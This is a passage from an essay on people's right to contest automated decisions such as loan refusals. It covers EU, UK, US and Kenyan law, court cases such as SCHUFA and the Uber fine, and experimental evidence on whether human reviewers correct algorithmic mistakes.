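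AI might also make institutions easier to question, which would weaken the assumption that people are easier to challenge than machines. Caputo (2026) makes this argument about American government in *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement*. As agencies took on more technical problems, he argues, courts and the public found their decisions harder to understand, and the procedures meant to keep agencies accountable added to the complexity. One recent revision of an air pollution standard took three years to change a single number. The agency had to process 700,000 comments and wrote a 200-page preamble. AI could explain such material in plain language, identify the assumptions that matter, and let outsiders search a huge record cheaply.

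Agencies also use AI, and reported more than 3,600 uses in their latest inventory. Caputo would require them to keep a dossier on each system they use in a decision, recording its purpose, evaluation, monitoring and versions. An update that effectively changed the rule the system applies would need new legal process. Courts would defer to agencies that had audited their systems properly, and would no longer defer to agencies simply because they have expertise.

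Much of this would help someone who thinks a rule is wrong, or who wants to know which version of a model assessed her. It would help less with a false entry in one file, because a single entry hardly affects the results of an audit. If deferring to the audit made a court less willing to look at individual files, the person with the false entry could be worse off.

### A right to contest, whoever hears it

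Kaminski and Urban (2021), in *The Right to Contest AI*, argue for an individual right to contest AI decisions, modelled on due process, which Huq's choice between a human decision and a good machine leaves out. They observe that American proposals for regulating AI mostly govern systems as a whole, often before anyone uses them, and they want individuals to have this right as well. The designs they compare differ in how precisely the law specifies the procedure and in whether it also gives people substantive rights. Neither choice determines whether the reviewer is human.

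The right to contest a decision is easier to defend when it is separated from the right to a human reviewer. A precise rule could require a lender to correct a debt within ten days of the creditor's confirmation, and software could comply with it. A looser standard, such as a duty to consider any relevant change in circumstances, would cover the job contract but leave much more to the reviewer's judgement, so the case for a human reviewer is stronger there.

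The right to human review also protects people Huq leaves out, those with a false record in a good system. Huq would answer that reviewing individual cases takes time away from improving the system. It does, but it takes less time if software handles the simple challenges.

With no human at any stage, a right to contest risks becoming an endless loop, in which one program rejects an objection and another confirms the rejection. If both make the same mistake, the applicant can object as often as she likes without getting it corrected.

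### If machines became the better reviewers

Suppose a machine reviewer corrected more mistakes than any human, introduced fewer, and listened so well that most people felt understood. The practical argument for human review would then fail, as would the part of the dignity argument about patience and attention. Legitimacy in Abiri's sense would depend on whether people came to trust the machine. Huq suspects they might, since what seems dehumanising today may seem ordinary to our children.

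The role-reversibility argument would still hold if machines became better judges, because they still couldn't go to prison. Brennan-Marquez and Henderson designed it for this situation. Endicott and Yeung's argument would hold too, since the software they imagine already predicts perfectly. Answerability would also remain, though mostly as a demand that people take responsibility for the system. So would part of the dignity argument, for anyone who wants recognition from an equal and not just a good listener.

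Acting on these arguments would then leave more mistakes uncorrected. If the machine would correct 90 of every 100 mistaken loan refusals and a person only 70, a lender that used only human reviewers would leave 20 more people without loans they should have had. The harm is greater when the stakes are higher. The reasons for a human judge are strongest in a criminal trial, but the additional mistakes there would include sending innocent people to prison.

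For loans and most benefits, an organisation could largely avoid this drawback by having the machine review every objection first and offering a human review to anyone still dissatisfied. The machine's corrections would stand, and the remaining applicants could put their case to a person accountable for the result. Some would win when they shouldn't, but people would have fewer cases to hear. Brennan-Marquez and Henderson would still object to this arrangement in a criminal court, because the first verdict would come from a machine that can never stand trial itself.

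## What does the law require?

People in the European Union have had a right to human review of some automated decisions since May 2018, when the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) began to apply. Article 22 sets out this right and its narrow conditions. Whether the refused loan applicant can use it depends largely on whether one of the lender's employees took part in the refusal, and on what that employee did.

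### Article 22 of the GDPR

The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU), which has the final say on what EU law means, identified three conditions for Article 22 to apply in *SCHUFA*, a case about credit scores (CJEU, 2023). There must be a decision, it must be based solely on automated processing, and it must have legal effects on the person or affect her in a similarly significant way. The GDPR's preamble gives the automatic refusal of an online credit application as an example of such a decision. So Article 22 covers the applicant's refusal if the software turned her down before any employee looked at her file.

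The court held that the article prohibits such decisions in principle, although its wording, a "right not to be subject to" them, sounds like something people have to claim. A lender that can't rely on an exception therefore breaks the law when its software rejects an applicant, even if she never complains.

There are three exceptions:

- The decision is necessary for entering into or carrying out a contract with the person.
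- EU or national law authorises the decision and lays down suitable safeguards.
- The person has explicitly consented.

A lender would probably rely on the contract or consent, and an applicant could dispute either. A bank with thousands of online applications a day can argue that it needs software to decide them, but a small lender with a few dozen a week would find that harder to argue. Consent has to be freely given, which is doubtful if people can't apply without ticking the box.

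Under both exceptions, the lender must at least let the applicant express her point of view, contest the decision, and have a person intervene on the lender's behalf. If a national law authorises the decision instead, that law must, according to the CJEU, include the same three safeguards, as well as measures to minimise and correct errors.

Article 22 doesn't describe what the review should involve. European data protection regulators wrote in guidelines revised in 2018 that the reviewer needs the authority and ability to change the decision, and should consider all the relevant data, including anything new the person provides. On that reading, the applicant could send the creditor's letter and her job contract, and the reviewer would have to consider them. But the guidelines are not binding, and they don't settle how strong her evidence must be. The reviewer also doesn't have to be independent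 of the lender.

Article 22 entitles the applicant to human intervention if she asks for it, so a program that reviewed objections would not satisfy the article by itself, however accurate it was. The lender could still have software check the creditor's letter first and correct the refusal within minutes, and she might then have no reason to ask for a person.

### When a credit agency supplies the score

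SCHUFA is a private German company that supplies credit scores. A lender refused a loan to a woman, whom the court called OQ, after receiving negative information about her from SCHUFA. She asked SCHUFA to give her the data it held on her and to erase some entries she said were wrong. SCHUFA told her the score and outlined its methods, but withheld the factors it had used and their weights as trade secrets. It also said that its clients made the decisions and that it only gave them information.

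If that was right, she had nobody to ask for an explanation. SCHUFA would not have to explain an automated decision it hadn't made, and the lender generally couldn't explain a score that someone else had calculated. The regulator rejected her complaint in 2020. She appealed to a court in Wiesbaden, which asked the CJEU whether calculating a score could itself be an automated decision.

The CJEU held that a credit score is itself an automated decision under Article 22 of the GDPR if the lender "draws strongly" on it in deciding whether to make, carry out or end a contract. The Wiesbaden court had found that banks refused consumers' loan applications in almost all cases where the score was too low. If the score counted only as preparation, companies could avoid Article 22 by having one company calculate the score and another act on it.

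An agency in SCHUFA's position therefore needs one of the three exceptions before it can calculate such a score, and has to give people information about how it calculated the score. SCHUFA's only possible basis for an exception was a German statute. The Wiesbaden court doubted that the statute was sufficient, partly because it regulated the use of scores and not their calculation. The CJEU sent that question back to the Wiesbaden court without deciding it in December 2023, more than five years after OQ first complained.

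Other authorities have since applied Article 22 to credit scoring. PPC Land's *Dutch regulator fines Uber 825 million euros over automated driver blocking* reports that in 2025 Austria's data protection authority found automated credit scoring indicators unlawful, and a German court ordered SCHUFA to explain how it had calculated individual scores.

The judgment is less clearly useful to the loan applicant, whose lender calculates its own score. The CJEU emphasised that OQ's case involved three parties, and that she could be left without legal protection because the agency calculated the score and the lender decided on the loan. That problem doesn't arise when one company holds the file, runs the model and refuses the loan. A court could still treat a score that nearly always determines the result as the decision itself, whoever calculates it. The lender would answer that its loan officer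 made the decision and the score was only advice.

The court also did not specify how strongly a lender must rely on a score. A lender that follows the score in almost all cases clearly relies on it enough. If a bank approved 30% of the people with low scores after looking at their circumstances, the agency would have a much better argument that the bank was making the decisions.

### The explanation a person can demand

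The GDPR mentions explanations in its preamble but not in Article 22. A preamble is not binding on its own, so lawyers argued for years about whether the regulation gave people a right to an explanation. The CJEU's *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025) largely settled this legally, though philosophers still disagree about whether people are morally entitled to one.

The case began when a mobile phone operator refused a customer, CK, a contract costing €10 a month because an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet had found that she wasn't creditworthy enough. The agency then gave her information showing that she had very good credit, and told her that it had given certain socio-demographic data "equal weighting". An Austrian court ruled in 2019 that this explanation was inadequate. The agency provided nothing more, and the City of Vienna, which was responsible for enforcing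 the ruling, decided that the agency had already done enough.

CK challenged that decision in Vienna's administrative court, which appointed an expert to work out what information the agency had to give her. The expert's list included the data about her, the mathematical formula, the value she had received for each factor, and the ranges within which different data received the same value. The agency was also to provide a list of scores it had produced by the same method in the six months before and after hers, so that she could check the information it gave her.

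The CJEU, by contrast, found a right to an explanation in Article 15 of the GDPR, which entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in automated decisions. The court reasoned that this information is mainly meant to let people use their rights under Article 22, and that they can't properly contest a decision without understanding the reasons for it. The company must therefore explain the procedure and principles it actually applied, in a form the person can understand, however complex its system is. A formula alone isn't concise and intelligible enough, nor is a detailed description of every step.

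Because of the word "actually", a chat assistant that looked at the applicant's file and made up a plausible reason for the refusal would not meet this standard, even if she found the reason convincing. If the Vienna court confirmed that the result the agency had given CK differed from the one that had lost her the contract, the agency also had to explain the difference.

The court suggested that it could be enough to tell people how far a change in their data would have led to a different result. Some of these counterfactual explanations, such as the one about €200 more a month, give the loan applicant no grounds for a challenge. If the lender offered her only that one, she could reply that it falls short because the court tied the explanation to her ability to contest the decision. The judgment supports her on the purpose of the explanation, but it does not give national courts a test for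 deciding which of several true counterfactuals a company must disclose.

For the settled debt, she has a simpler option. Article 15 also entitles her to a copy of the data the lender holds about her, which the court pointed to as the way to check whether the data are correct. Article 16 then lets her have errors corrected. Both rights apply even if a person made the decision. But correcting the record doesn't oblige the lender to reconsider the loan, so the refusal might stand.

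Companies can no longer refuse to explain a decision just by invoking trade secrets. If a company thinks an explanation would reveal a trade secret or expose other people's data, it must give the information to the regulator or the court, which decides how much the person may see. Austrian law had generally denied access whenever it would compromise a trade secret, but the CJEU held that the GDPR does not allow such a rule. According to the CJEU's press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), national courts elsewhere in the EU must follow the ruling when the same issue arises.

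### The Uber fine

In August 2026 the Dutch data protection authority fined Uber €824.99 million for automated decisions about its drivers. The case began when a human rights group took complaints from 171 French drivers to the French regulator, CNIL. The Dutch authority took over the case because Uber has its European headquarters in the Netherlands.

According to the European Data Protection Board's *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making*, between 2018 and 2022 Uber's systems temporarily deactivated the accounts of drivers who were suspected of fraud or had low customer ratings, and permanently deactivated accounts whose ratings stayed low. Drivers lost their income from Uber while they were shut out. The Dutch data protection authority also found that Uber had not told them enough about the automated decisions.

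According to Sterling in *Exclusive-Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions*, the systems could flag drivers for suspected fraud, such as taking a detour to inflate the fare or accepting a trip without intending to complete it. A driver could have a good answer to either accusation that the location data didn't contain, such as a closed road or a passenger who asked to stop somewhere.

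The Dutch authority found that Uber had no human reviewers for the decisions. CNIL's *Automated decisions* (2026) describes a "complete absence of human intervention" in them. The case is therefore a fairly simple application of Article 22, and it gives little guidance on how much a person would have had to do to take the decisions outside that article.

Uber disputes the facts as well as the size of the fine. It told Reuters that its policies include human review and let drivers dispute suspensions. It also said that suspensions for suspected fraud were usually brief and that it had never automated permanent deactivations. It argued that few drivers were affected, since it deactivated 126 in Europe for low ratings in 2021. That figure excludes temporary suspensions, which could still cost a driver a week's rent.

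Uber has stopped the practices, according to the European Data Protection Board. Uber has also appealed, and as of 8 October 2026 no court had made a final decision. Courts have reduced or overturned large GDPR fines before. The fine was about 1.85% of Uber's worldwide turnover in 2025, and the maximum is 4%. A Swiss digital rights group is preparing a separate class action to seek compensation for the drivers, who receive none of the money from a fine.

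### The AI Act

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, regulates AI systems according to the risk they pose. It classes many systems used in lending, employment, education and law enforcement as high-risk and requires human oversight of them.

Developers must design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Those people must be able to understand a system's limits, stay alert to automation bias (the tendency to follow a machine's output even when they should question it), and disregard or reverse the system's output. Organisations that use such systems must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

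These duties concern a human in the loop, or someone supervising the system as a whole. They don't give the loan applicant anyone to argue with, and an overseer could follow every instruction without ever hearing about the creditor's letter.

Article 86, reproduced in Prighter's *Chapter 9 (Art. 72 — 94)*, gives the affected person a right to an explanation. It applies when an organisation bases a decision on the output of a listed high-risk system, and the decision significantly affects her in a way she considers harmful to her health, safety or fundamental rights. The organisation must then explain the system's role in the decision and the main elements of the decision.

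Article 86 covers people whom Article 22 leaves out, because it doesn't require the decision to be solely automated. If a loan officer refused the applicant after reading the score, the lender would still have to explain what part the score had played. But Article 86 applies only where other EU law doesn't already give her the same right, and it doesn't entitle her to a review. She could complain to the authority that supervises AI systems, but that isn't the same as having someone at the lender reconsider her application.

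*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI and published in the Official Journal of the European Union on 24 July 2026, postponed much of the Act. According to its preamble, this was because the technical standards that companies need and the national bodies that would check compliance were late. The rules for stand-alone high-risk systems, including those used in credit assessment and employment, moved from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027, according to the National Law Review.

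The date for Article 86 is less certain. The amended timetable in ai-act-law.eu's *Art. 113 AI Act Entry into force and application* postpones the first three sections of Chapter III, which contain the classification of high-risk systems and the oversight duties. Article 86 is in Chapter IX, so the general date of 2 August 2026 seems to apply. A lender could object that no system legally counts as high-risk until the classification rules apply in December 2027. An applicant could answer that Article 86 refers to systems "listed in Annex III", and that the list already exists. Until a court or the European Commission resolves this, people who rely on Article 86 can expect a dispute about whether it is in force.

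The Commission proposed separate changes to Article 22 of the GDPR in November 2025, but they were still only a proposal when the Dutch authority fined Uber. According to PPC Land, they would turn the article from an individual right into a list of conditions under which automated decisions are allowed. They would also state that a company may leave a decision entirely to software even if a person could have made it. That would weaken the applicant's argument that automation wasn't necessary for her contract, because she could no longer prove it by pointing to the lender's own loan officers.

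### Complaints about online platforms

The EU's Digital Services Act, which has applied in full since February 2024, requires platforms to give reasons when they remove a post or suspend an account for illegal content or for breaking their rules. They must also state whether they used automated means. The user then has at least six months to complain through a free internal system. If the complaint shows that the decision was wrong, the platform must reverse it without undue delay.

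Platforms can't decide these complaints "solely on the basis of automated means", and appropriately qualified staff must supervise the decisions. Platforms may automate the first decision, and users have the same right to complain whether a person or a machine made it. Very small companies are mostly exempt. The Digital Omnibus on AI did not amend this law.

The law requires a human to supervise complaint decisions, but this could mean reading each one or only checking a sample and approving the rest in batches. A sample check may not help a user whose joke the software mistook for a threat, because that user needs someone to read the joke. Users who remain dissatisfied can go to an independent dispute settlement body, although its decisions don't bind the platform.

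### Outside the European Union

The United Kingdom kept the GDPR when it left the EU, but has since loosened Article 22. Under the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, whose rules on automated decisions took effect in February 2026, organisations can make significant decisions by software alone for most purposes, as long as they provide safeguards. These resemble the GDPR's: organisations must give people information about the decision and let them make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the result. Stricter limits remain for sensitive data, such as health data.

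For the loan applicant, the main difference is that a British lender no longer has to show that automation was necessary or that she consented. She loses the protection of a general ban, but her rights after a refusal are much the same. She can still get human review on request, which many of the arguments for human involvement support.

American law is more scattered. Colorado's first AI statute, signed in 2024, required an appeal with human review only where technically feasible, and legislators postponed it before it took effect. In 2025, California's privacy regulator adopted rules on technology that replaces or substantially replaces human decision-making. From 1 January 2027, businesses that use it for significant decisions about housing, jobs, health care or finance must explain, on request, how it worked in a person's case. They must also let people opt out unless an exception applies,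 such as the one for businesses that offer an appeal to a human reviewer with authority to overturn the decision.

California's privacy law exempts much of the financial data that lenders hold, so a loan applicant there would rely mainly on older federal laws, which apply whether or not software made the decision. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act entitles her to the specific reasons for a refusal. If a credit bureau lists a debt she has settled as open, the Fair Credit Reporting Act lets her dispute the entry, and the bureau generally has 30 days to investigate.

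Kenya's data regulator has adopted rules closer to the European model. PPC Land reports that the 2026 rules require a way for people to contest an automated decision before a person with authority to reverse it.

| Law | Who is covered | Explanation owed | Right to object | Must a human review it? | When it applies |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR (EU) | People significantly affected by solely automated decisions | The procedure and principles actually applied | Yes | Yes, on request | Since May 2018 |
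| AI Act (EU) | People significantly affected by decisions based on listed high-risk systems | The system's role and the main elements of the decision | Only a complaint to a public authority | No, but people must oversee the system | Oversight from 2 December 2027; explanation arguably since 2 August 2026 |
| Digital Services Act (EU) | Users of all but the smallest platforms | Reasons, and whether the platform used automation | Yes, for at least six months | Qualified staff must supervise | Fully since February 2024 |
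| Data (Use and Access) Act (UK) | People significantly affected by decisions without meaningful human involvement | Information about the decision | Yes | Yes, on request | Since February 2026 |
| California privacy rules | People facing significant decisions by technology that replaces human judgement | How the technology worked in their case | Opt-out, or an appeal in some cases | Yes, if the business offers an appeal instead of an opt-out | From 1 January 2027 |

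### A human in name only

The main protections in the GDPR, the British law and California's rules apply only if no person was really involved in the decision. A lender that wants to avoid them can have an employee approve each refusal before it takes effect.

This could leave the loan applicant worse off than full automation would. If the employee's approval counts as human involvement, Article 22 no longer applies. The applicant then loses her right to have a person consider her objection, and also the right to an explanation that the CJEU found in Article 15. The law treats human involvement in the original decision as a substitute for human review, even though only the reviewer would see the creditor's letter.

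Regulators and courts have tried to prevent this by asking what the person did. Under the 2018 European guidelines, a company can't escape Article 22 by fabricating human involvement, and routinely applying a system's output without influencing the result doesn't count as human involvement. PPC Land reports that the Dutch authority argued in draft guidance from March 2025 that assessors need real power to overrule the software and must use that power when a case calls for it. Under British law, the test is whether the involvement was "meaningful", which the government can define further by regulation. California's more specific rules require the person to know how to interpret the output, analyse it together with other relevant information, and have authority to change the decision.

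We can learn more about the limits of nominal human involvement from an earlier Uber case than from the 2026 fine. In 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal considered the cases of drivers whom Uber had accused of fraud and removed from its platform. Uber said that its employees had been involved in the decisions, but the court was not satisfied that their role was more than symbolic, and treated the decisions as automated.

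Even a good definition is hard for the applicant to use, because she can't see whether the employee spent 20 minutes on her file or 20 seconds, or whether he has ever disagreed with the score. The lender has that information, and the GDPR requires it to be able to show that it processes data lawfully. A court or regulator could therefore reasonably ask it for records of how long employees spend on each case, what they look at and how often they depart from the software's recommendation.

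The employee might review every case carefully and still rarely disagree with the model, because a careful reviewer will usually agree with a good model. If he had approved 4,000 refusals without once asking an applicant for a document, that would be stronger evidence that he wasn't really reviewing them. None of these definitions guarantees that people who are properly involved will catch many errors. Whether they do is a separate, empirical question.

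The loophole of adding a nominal human is smaller when a person's rights depend on the effect of the decision instead of how the organisation made it. A platform user in the EU can complain about a deleted post without first proving that software deleted it. An American lender must give a rejected applicant reasons even if a loan officer wrote the refusal by hand, so it can't avoid that duty by adding a nominal human.

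People also have to know about a right before they can use it. In research the Dutch authority published in April 2026, nearly two in five residents of the Netherlands did not know they could ask for human intervention when an automated system makes a decision about them. The loan applicant might be one of them, and a lender that mentions the right only deep in its privacy policy will receive few objections.

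## Does human review correct mistakes?

Suppose a loan officer approves the model's refusals before the lender sends them, and a reviewer handles objections afterwards. Regulators often call both jobs human oversight, although only the reviewer hears from the applicant. The EU's data protection supervisor, for example, describes bringing in human judgement during design, during real-time monitoring and after the decision (EDPS, 2025).

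Most experiments study the officer's job, and their results are discouraging. Researchers have studied the reviewer's job much less, although the case for human review often depends on it.

### Approving what the machine has decided

Automation bias, or following a machine too readily, can lead to two kinds of error. In an omission error, a person fails to act because the system raised no alarm. For example, a loan officer might never check whether an applicant's debt is still open because the software didn't flag it. In a commission error, a person follows the system's advice despite evidence that it is wrong. The loan officer might see a bank statement showing that the applicant paid the debt, but refuse her anyway because of the score.

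*The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (Green, 2022) examines 41 laws, guidelines and other official documents that call for people to oversee algorithms. Twenty restrict decisions made "solely" by automated means, 14 stress that officials must keep their discretion, and seven ask for "meaningful" human input. Green argues that the evidence supports none of these approaches, because people are bad at telling when an algorithm is wrong. London police officers using live facial recognition judged its matches correct three times as often as they were. American judges often depart from risk scores, but frequently to detain people whose scores favored release, and they are often harsher on Black defendants than on white defendants with the same score.

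The usual remedies don't help much either. Explanations can make people trust a recommendation more even when it is wrong, and automation bias persists after training. Green thinks this is partly because the task is hard. An agency usually adopts an algorithm because it predicts better than the staff do, and then asks those staff to spot its mistakes.

Green also objects that oversight policies make flawed systems look safe and shift the blame to junior staff. After Detroit police arrested a man because of a false facial recognition match, the companies behind the system and the police chief blamed the officers. The chief had admitted that the system was wrong 96% of the time.

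Green extends the criticism to review after an objection. Green rightly notes that many people don't know how to ask for it, and that a remedy may come too late to prevent harm. Green also argues that reviewers are unlikely to improve most decisions, because people override algorithms badly. That prediction is less secure, since it relies on studies of people using or checking an algorithm's advice, not of reviewers who have just received new evidence, such as a creditor's letter.

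### Does adding a person improve accuracy?

In Sele and Chugunova's experiment, students at ETH Zurich used short personal profiles to predict how well other people had done in a maths test. They could take advice from a statistical model or from other people, and the two sources gave almost identical estimates. Letting students adjust the advice raised the share choosing the model by 7 percentage points but made the predictions less accurate. Students were less likely to adjust estimates with large errors than those with small ones, and when they did adjust the worst estimates, which a human in the loop is supposed to catch, they tended to change them less.

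The students had little information beyond the profiles, so they had few ways to discover that an estimate was badly wrong. A larger body of research suggests that this isn't the only reason. In *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, Michelle Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) combined 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. People with AI did 0.64 standard deviations (Hedges' g) better than people alone, but 0.23 worse than whichever of the two was better alone. In tasks that involved choosing between fixed options, such as loan decisions, the shortfall was 0.27.

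The result depended heavily on who was better to begin with. Where people outperformed the AI, the combination beat both by 0.46. Where the AI outperformed people, the combination fell short of the AI by 0.54. One set of experiments used the same design for several tasks:

| Task | AI alone | People alone | People with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 73% | 55% | 69% |
| Identifying birds in photographs | 73% | 81% | 90% |

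Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also better at knowing when to trust the AI. So if a lender chose its model because it outperformed the loan officers, and those officers check the model using the same information, the lender can expect worse decisions than the model would make alone, though probably better ones than the officers would make alone.

Most of those experiments used older kinds of AI. For *AutoAnalysis* (2026), the same researchers, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, had AI agents find and analyse studies of generative AI. The October 2026 version covers 1,955 results from 420 papers. People with AI again did better than people alone (by 0.53) but worse than whichever did better alone, the people or the AI (by 0.35), though only 171 results allowed the second comparison. The researchers checked the agents' work on only 30 papers at each stage.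 But the two analyses share almost no studies, so their agreement is fairly strong evidence that the pattern is real.

The newer analysis also found better results when people and AI did different parts of a task. This doesn't prove that dividing the work caused the improvement, since the experiments that divided it may have differed in other ways. In the 2024 analysis, only three experiments had assigned the parts in advance, and their average gain was too uncertain to distinguish from zero.

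### Judges who overrule a risk score

Laboratory volunteers may have less skill and less at stake than professionals. *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) studied 62 bail judges in a large city in the mid-Atlantic United States, who handled 37,855 cases between October 2016 and March 2020. An algorithm scored each defendant's risk of missing a court date or being arrested again, and recommended release or detention. The judges could overrule it for any reason, and did so in 12% of cases where it recommended release and 54% where it recommended detention.

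It is hard to tell whether the judges were right, because nobody knows what a detained defendant would have done if released. Suppose a judge releases 80% of defendants. The researchers wanted to compare the misconduct rate among those defendants with what it would have been if the court had released the 80% with the lowest risk scores. Some of that second group were in jail, so their misconduct rate is partly unknown. But the court assigned judges more or less at random among cases arising at the same time, so different judges saw similar defendants. Some judges released nearly everyone below a given score, and the researchers used the pattern across judges to estimate what would have happened if everyone below that score had gone free. Because they compared each judge with the algorithm at the same release rate, they also didn't mistake leniency for poor judgement.

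On average, the judges' overrides raised misconduct by 2.4 percentage points, or about 15%. Ninety per cent of judges did worse than the algorithm and 10% did better. Nearly 70% of judges would have got better results by choosing whom to override at random.

The better judges overruled the algorithm about as often as the others did, and they did so for defendants who looked similar in the recorded data. They seem to have made better use of information that the algorithm lacked. In a survey, they gave more weight to mental health, substance abuse and financial resources when setting bail, while the weaker judges gave more weight to demographic factors such as race. The weaker judges were also more likely to detain low-risk defendants after hearing a case in which someone else had been arrested for a serious violent crime while on release. This fits Meehl's warning about broken legs, since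 most of these judges thought they saw exceptions that weren't there.

The judges had written information that the algorithm did not use, but they generally decided before the hearing, without speaking to the defendant or either lawyer. Hearings lasted less than five minutes, and the defendant appeared by video from jail. So even these judges were mainly checking a recommendation, and the study can't show how they would have responded to a defendant who pointed out a mistake and could prove it.

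People may also follow a recommendation to protect themselves from blame. Albright studied bail judges in Kentucky who received algorithmic recommendations in some cases but not others. Lenient recommendations increased lenient decisions by 30–40% in marginal cases. McKay (2025) explains in *Who decides?* that adding recommendations changed what judges did even when the risk predictions stayed the same. Albright suggests that judges expected less blame for a mistaken decision if the algorithm had recommended it.

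A loan reviewer could have the same incentive to uphold refusals. She is responsible for the bad loan if she reverses a refusal and the borrower defaults. If she upholds a mistaken refusal, she has only confirmed the model's decision, and the lender may never find out that the applicant would have repaid.

### When people know the system is biased

The loan officer might do better if somebody told him what to look for. Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues tested something close to this for the European Commission's Joint Research Centre in *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*. First, 528 members of the public added up numbers against the clock and decided how much of an investment to return to a lender. Then 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany chose one person from each pair of these participants,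 as if hiring or lending to them. The professionals' pay depended on how one of their chosen candidates had performed.

Some professionals chose without help. Others saw grades from a "fair" AI that ignored gender and nationality, or from a "generic" one that used both and favoured men and Germans. The researchers told participants which AI they had, and warned those with the generic AI that relying on it might lead them to discriminate.

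Participants followed the fair AI and the generic AI equally. Those who chose without AI favoured women. This bias disappeared with the fair AI. With the generic AI, it became a bias against women, and participants also discriminated against Italians. Even when the AI graded one candidate two points higher than the other, participants picked that candidate only about 55% of the time, so Gaudeul and colleagues describe the behaviour as algorithm aversion rather than automation bias. Participants rejected a lot of the advice, partly to suit their own preferences, but this did not filter out the discrimination.

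Frequent disagreement with the software isn't necessarily a sign of good oversight, because a loan officer might overrule the model every day and still let its worst mistakes through.

The experiment gave participants little reason to resist the biased system. Most would have earned more by always following either AI, and rejected candidates could not complain. In later interviews, participants said they would put their company's interests before their own view of fairness. They also asked for guidance on when to overrule an AI and feedback on whether their decisions had been right.

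### How an objection changes the odds

Objections give reviewers new facts and help them choose which decisions to check. This choice matters because checking every decision can create more mistakes than it corrects. Suppose a lender refuses 10,000 people and 800 of the refusals are wrong. A reviewer recognises half of the wrong refusals but mistakenly reverses a tenth of the right ones. If she checked all 10,000, she would correct 400 mistakes and make 920 new ones.

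Now suppose that 100 of the 10,000 people appeal, and 60 of them are right. The same employee, with no more skill or evidence than before, would correct 30 mistakes and make 4 new ones. His review has become useful because 60% of the decisions he sees are wrong, compared with 8% before.

This works only if people with good grounds are more likely to appeal. If the 100 who appealed were a random sample, about 8 would have been wrongly refused, and the employee would correct 4 mistakes and make about 9 new ones. Huq expected wealth and education to be better predictors of who appeals than the merits of the case. To the extent that he is right, review would help less.

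New evidence should improve the odds further. A person with the creditor's letter can judge whether the applicant's debt is settled better than a model with an outdated record can. This resembles the experiments in which people outperformed the AI and the two together did better than either alone. A job contract is harder to assess because the reviewer has to decide how much it matters, and most of the bail judges handled that kind of information badly. These are inferences rather than findings, because none of the individual experiments described above let the affected person object and supply new facts.

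### What overturn rates leave out

The overturn rate is the most common statistic for contested decisions, and American health insurance provides some of the best data. Medicare, the public insurance programme mainly for older people, lets members choose private plans called Medicare Advantage. The insurers often require prior authorisation, meaning they must approve a treatment before covering it. They use AI for some of this work, but the published totals don't separate its decisions from those of staff.

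*Medicare Advantage Insurers Made Nearly 53 Million Prior Authorization Determinations in 2024* (2026), by the health policy research organisation KFF, reports that insurers fully or partly denied 4.1 million requests in 2024. Patients and their doctors appealed 11.5% of these denials, and the insurers fully or partly reversed 80.7% of the denials that were appealed.

The rate was even higher for short stays in skilled nursing facilities after hospital treatment, according to *Medicare Advantage Organizations Overturned Nearly All Appealed Prior Authorization Denials* (June 2026), by the US health department's inspector general (HHS OIG). The contractor naviHealth processed half of the requests for these stays, and insurers reversed 97% of its denials that patients appealed. A companion report, summarised by the American Hospital Association (AHA), gives much lower rates for other kinds of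 care. KFF's *Prior Authorization Metrics Provide New Insights into Insurer Practices, but Gaps Remain* (2026) compares the largest Medicare Advantage insurers in 2025 with the largest in two other markets, Medicaid managed care for people on low incomes and the federal marketplace for individual insurance.

| Denials | Period | Share appealed | Appeals that overturned the denial | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
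| Medicare Advantage, all services | 2024 | 11.5% | 80.7% | KFF |
| Medicare Advantage, skilled nursing facilities | June 2024 | 18% | 95% | HHS OIG |
| Medicare Advantage, inpatient rehabilitation | 2024 | Not given | 43% | AHA |
| Medicare Advantage, long-term care hospitals | 2024 | Not given | 36% | AHA |
| Traditional Medicare | 2022 | 6.4% | 28.7% | KFF |
| Medicare Advantage, largest insurers, non-urgent requests | 2025 | Not given | 67% | KFF |
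| Medicaid managed care, largest insurers, non-urgent requests | 2025 | Not given | 47% | KFF |
| Federal marketplace, largest insurers, non-urgent requests | 2025 | Not given | 43% | KFF |

An overturn rate of 95% could mean that reviewers are very good at finding mistakes, or that the original decisions were very bad. Perhaps only people with very strong cases appeal, or the insurer finds it cheaper to concede than to argue. KFF mentions that the original request may also have lacked a document that the patient's doctor supplied later. In that case, the insurer may have been right to refuse on the information it had, even though the appeal got the patient the right treatment.

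The lender's appeals show how misleading the overturn rate can be. Suppose its reviewers are better than the employee described above, and reverse 50 of the 60 mistaken refusals that were appealed and 5 of the 40 correct ones. Their overturn rate is 55%, so the lender could tell its regulator that it reverses more than half of contested refusals. But it corrected 50 of its 800 mistakes, or about 6%. Perfect reviewers would have corrected only 60, or 7.5%, because the other 740 people never appealed.

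The overturn rate can even fall as review corrects more mistakes. Suppose the lender makes appealing easier, and 1,000 people appeal, of whom 240 were wrongly refused. If the reviewers are as accurate as before, they reverse 200 of the 240 mistaken refusals and 95 of the 760 correct ones. The overturn rate drops from 55% to 29.5%, while the share of mistakes corrected rises from 6% to 25%. The lender also wrongly reverses 90 more refusals than before, which it would have to weigh against the 150 additional people who get the loans they should have had.

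Patients didn't appeal 82% of the denials for nursing facilities. Even if every appeal was decided correctly, the share of all denials that were mistaken could be anywhere from 17%, if the insurers were right about everyone who didn't appeal, to 99%, if they were wrong about all of them. HHS OIG concluded that the high overturn rate raised concerns about the people who never appealed, but we can't tell from that rate how many of them should have been approved.

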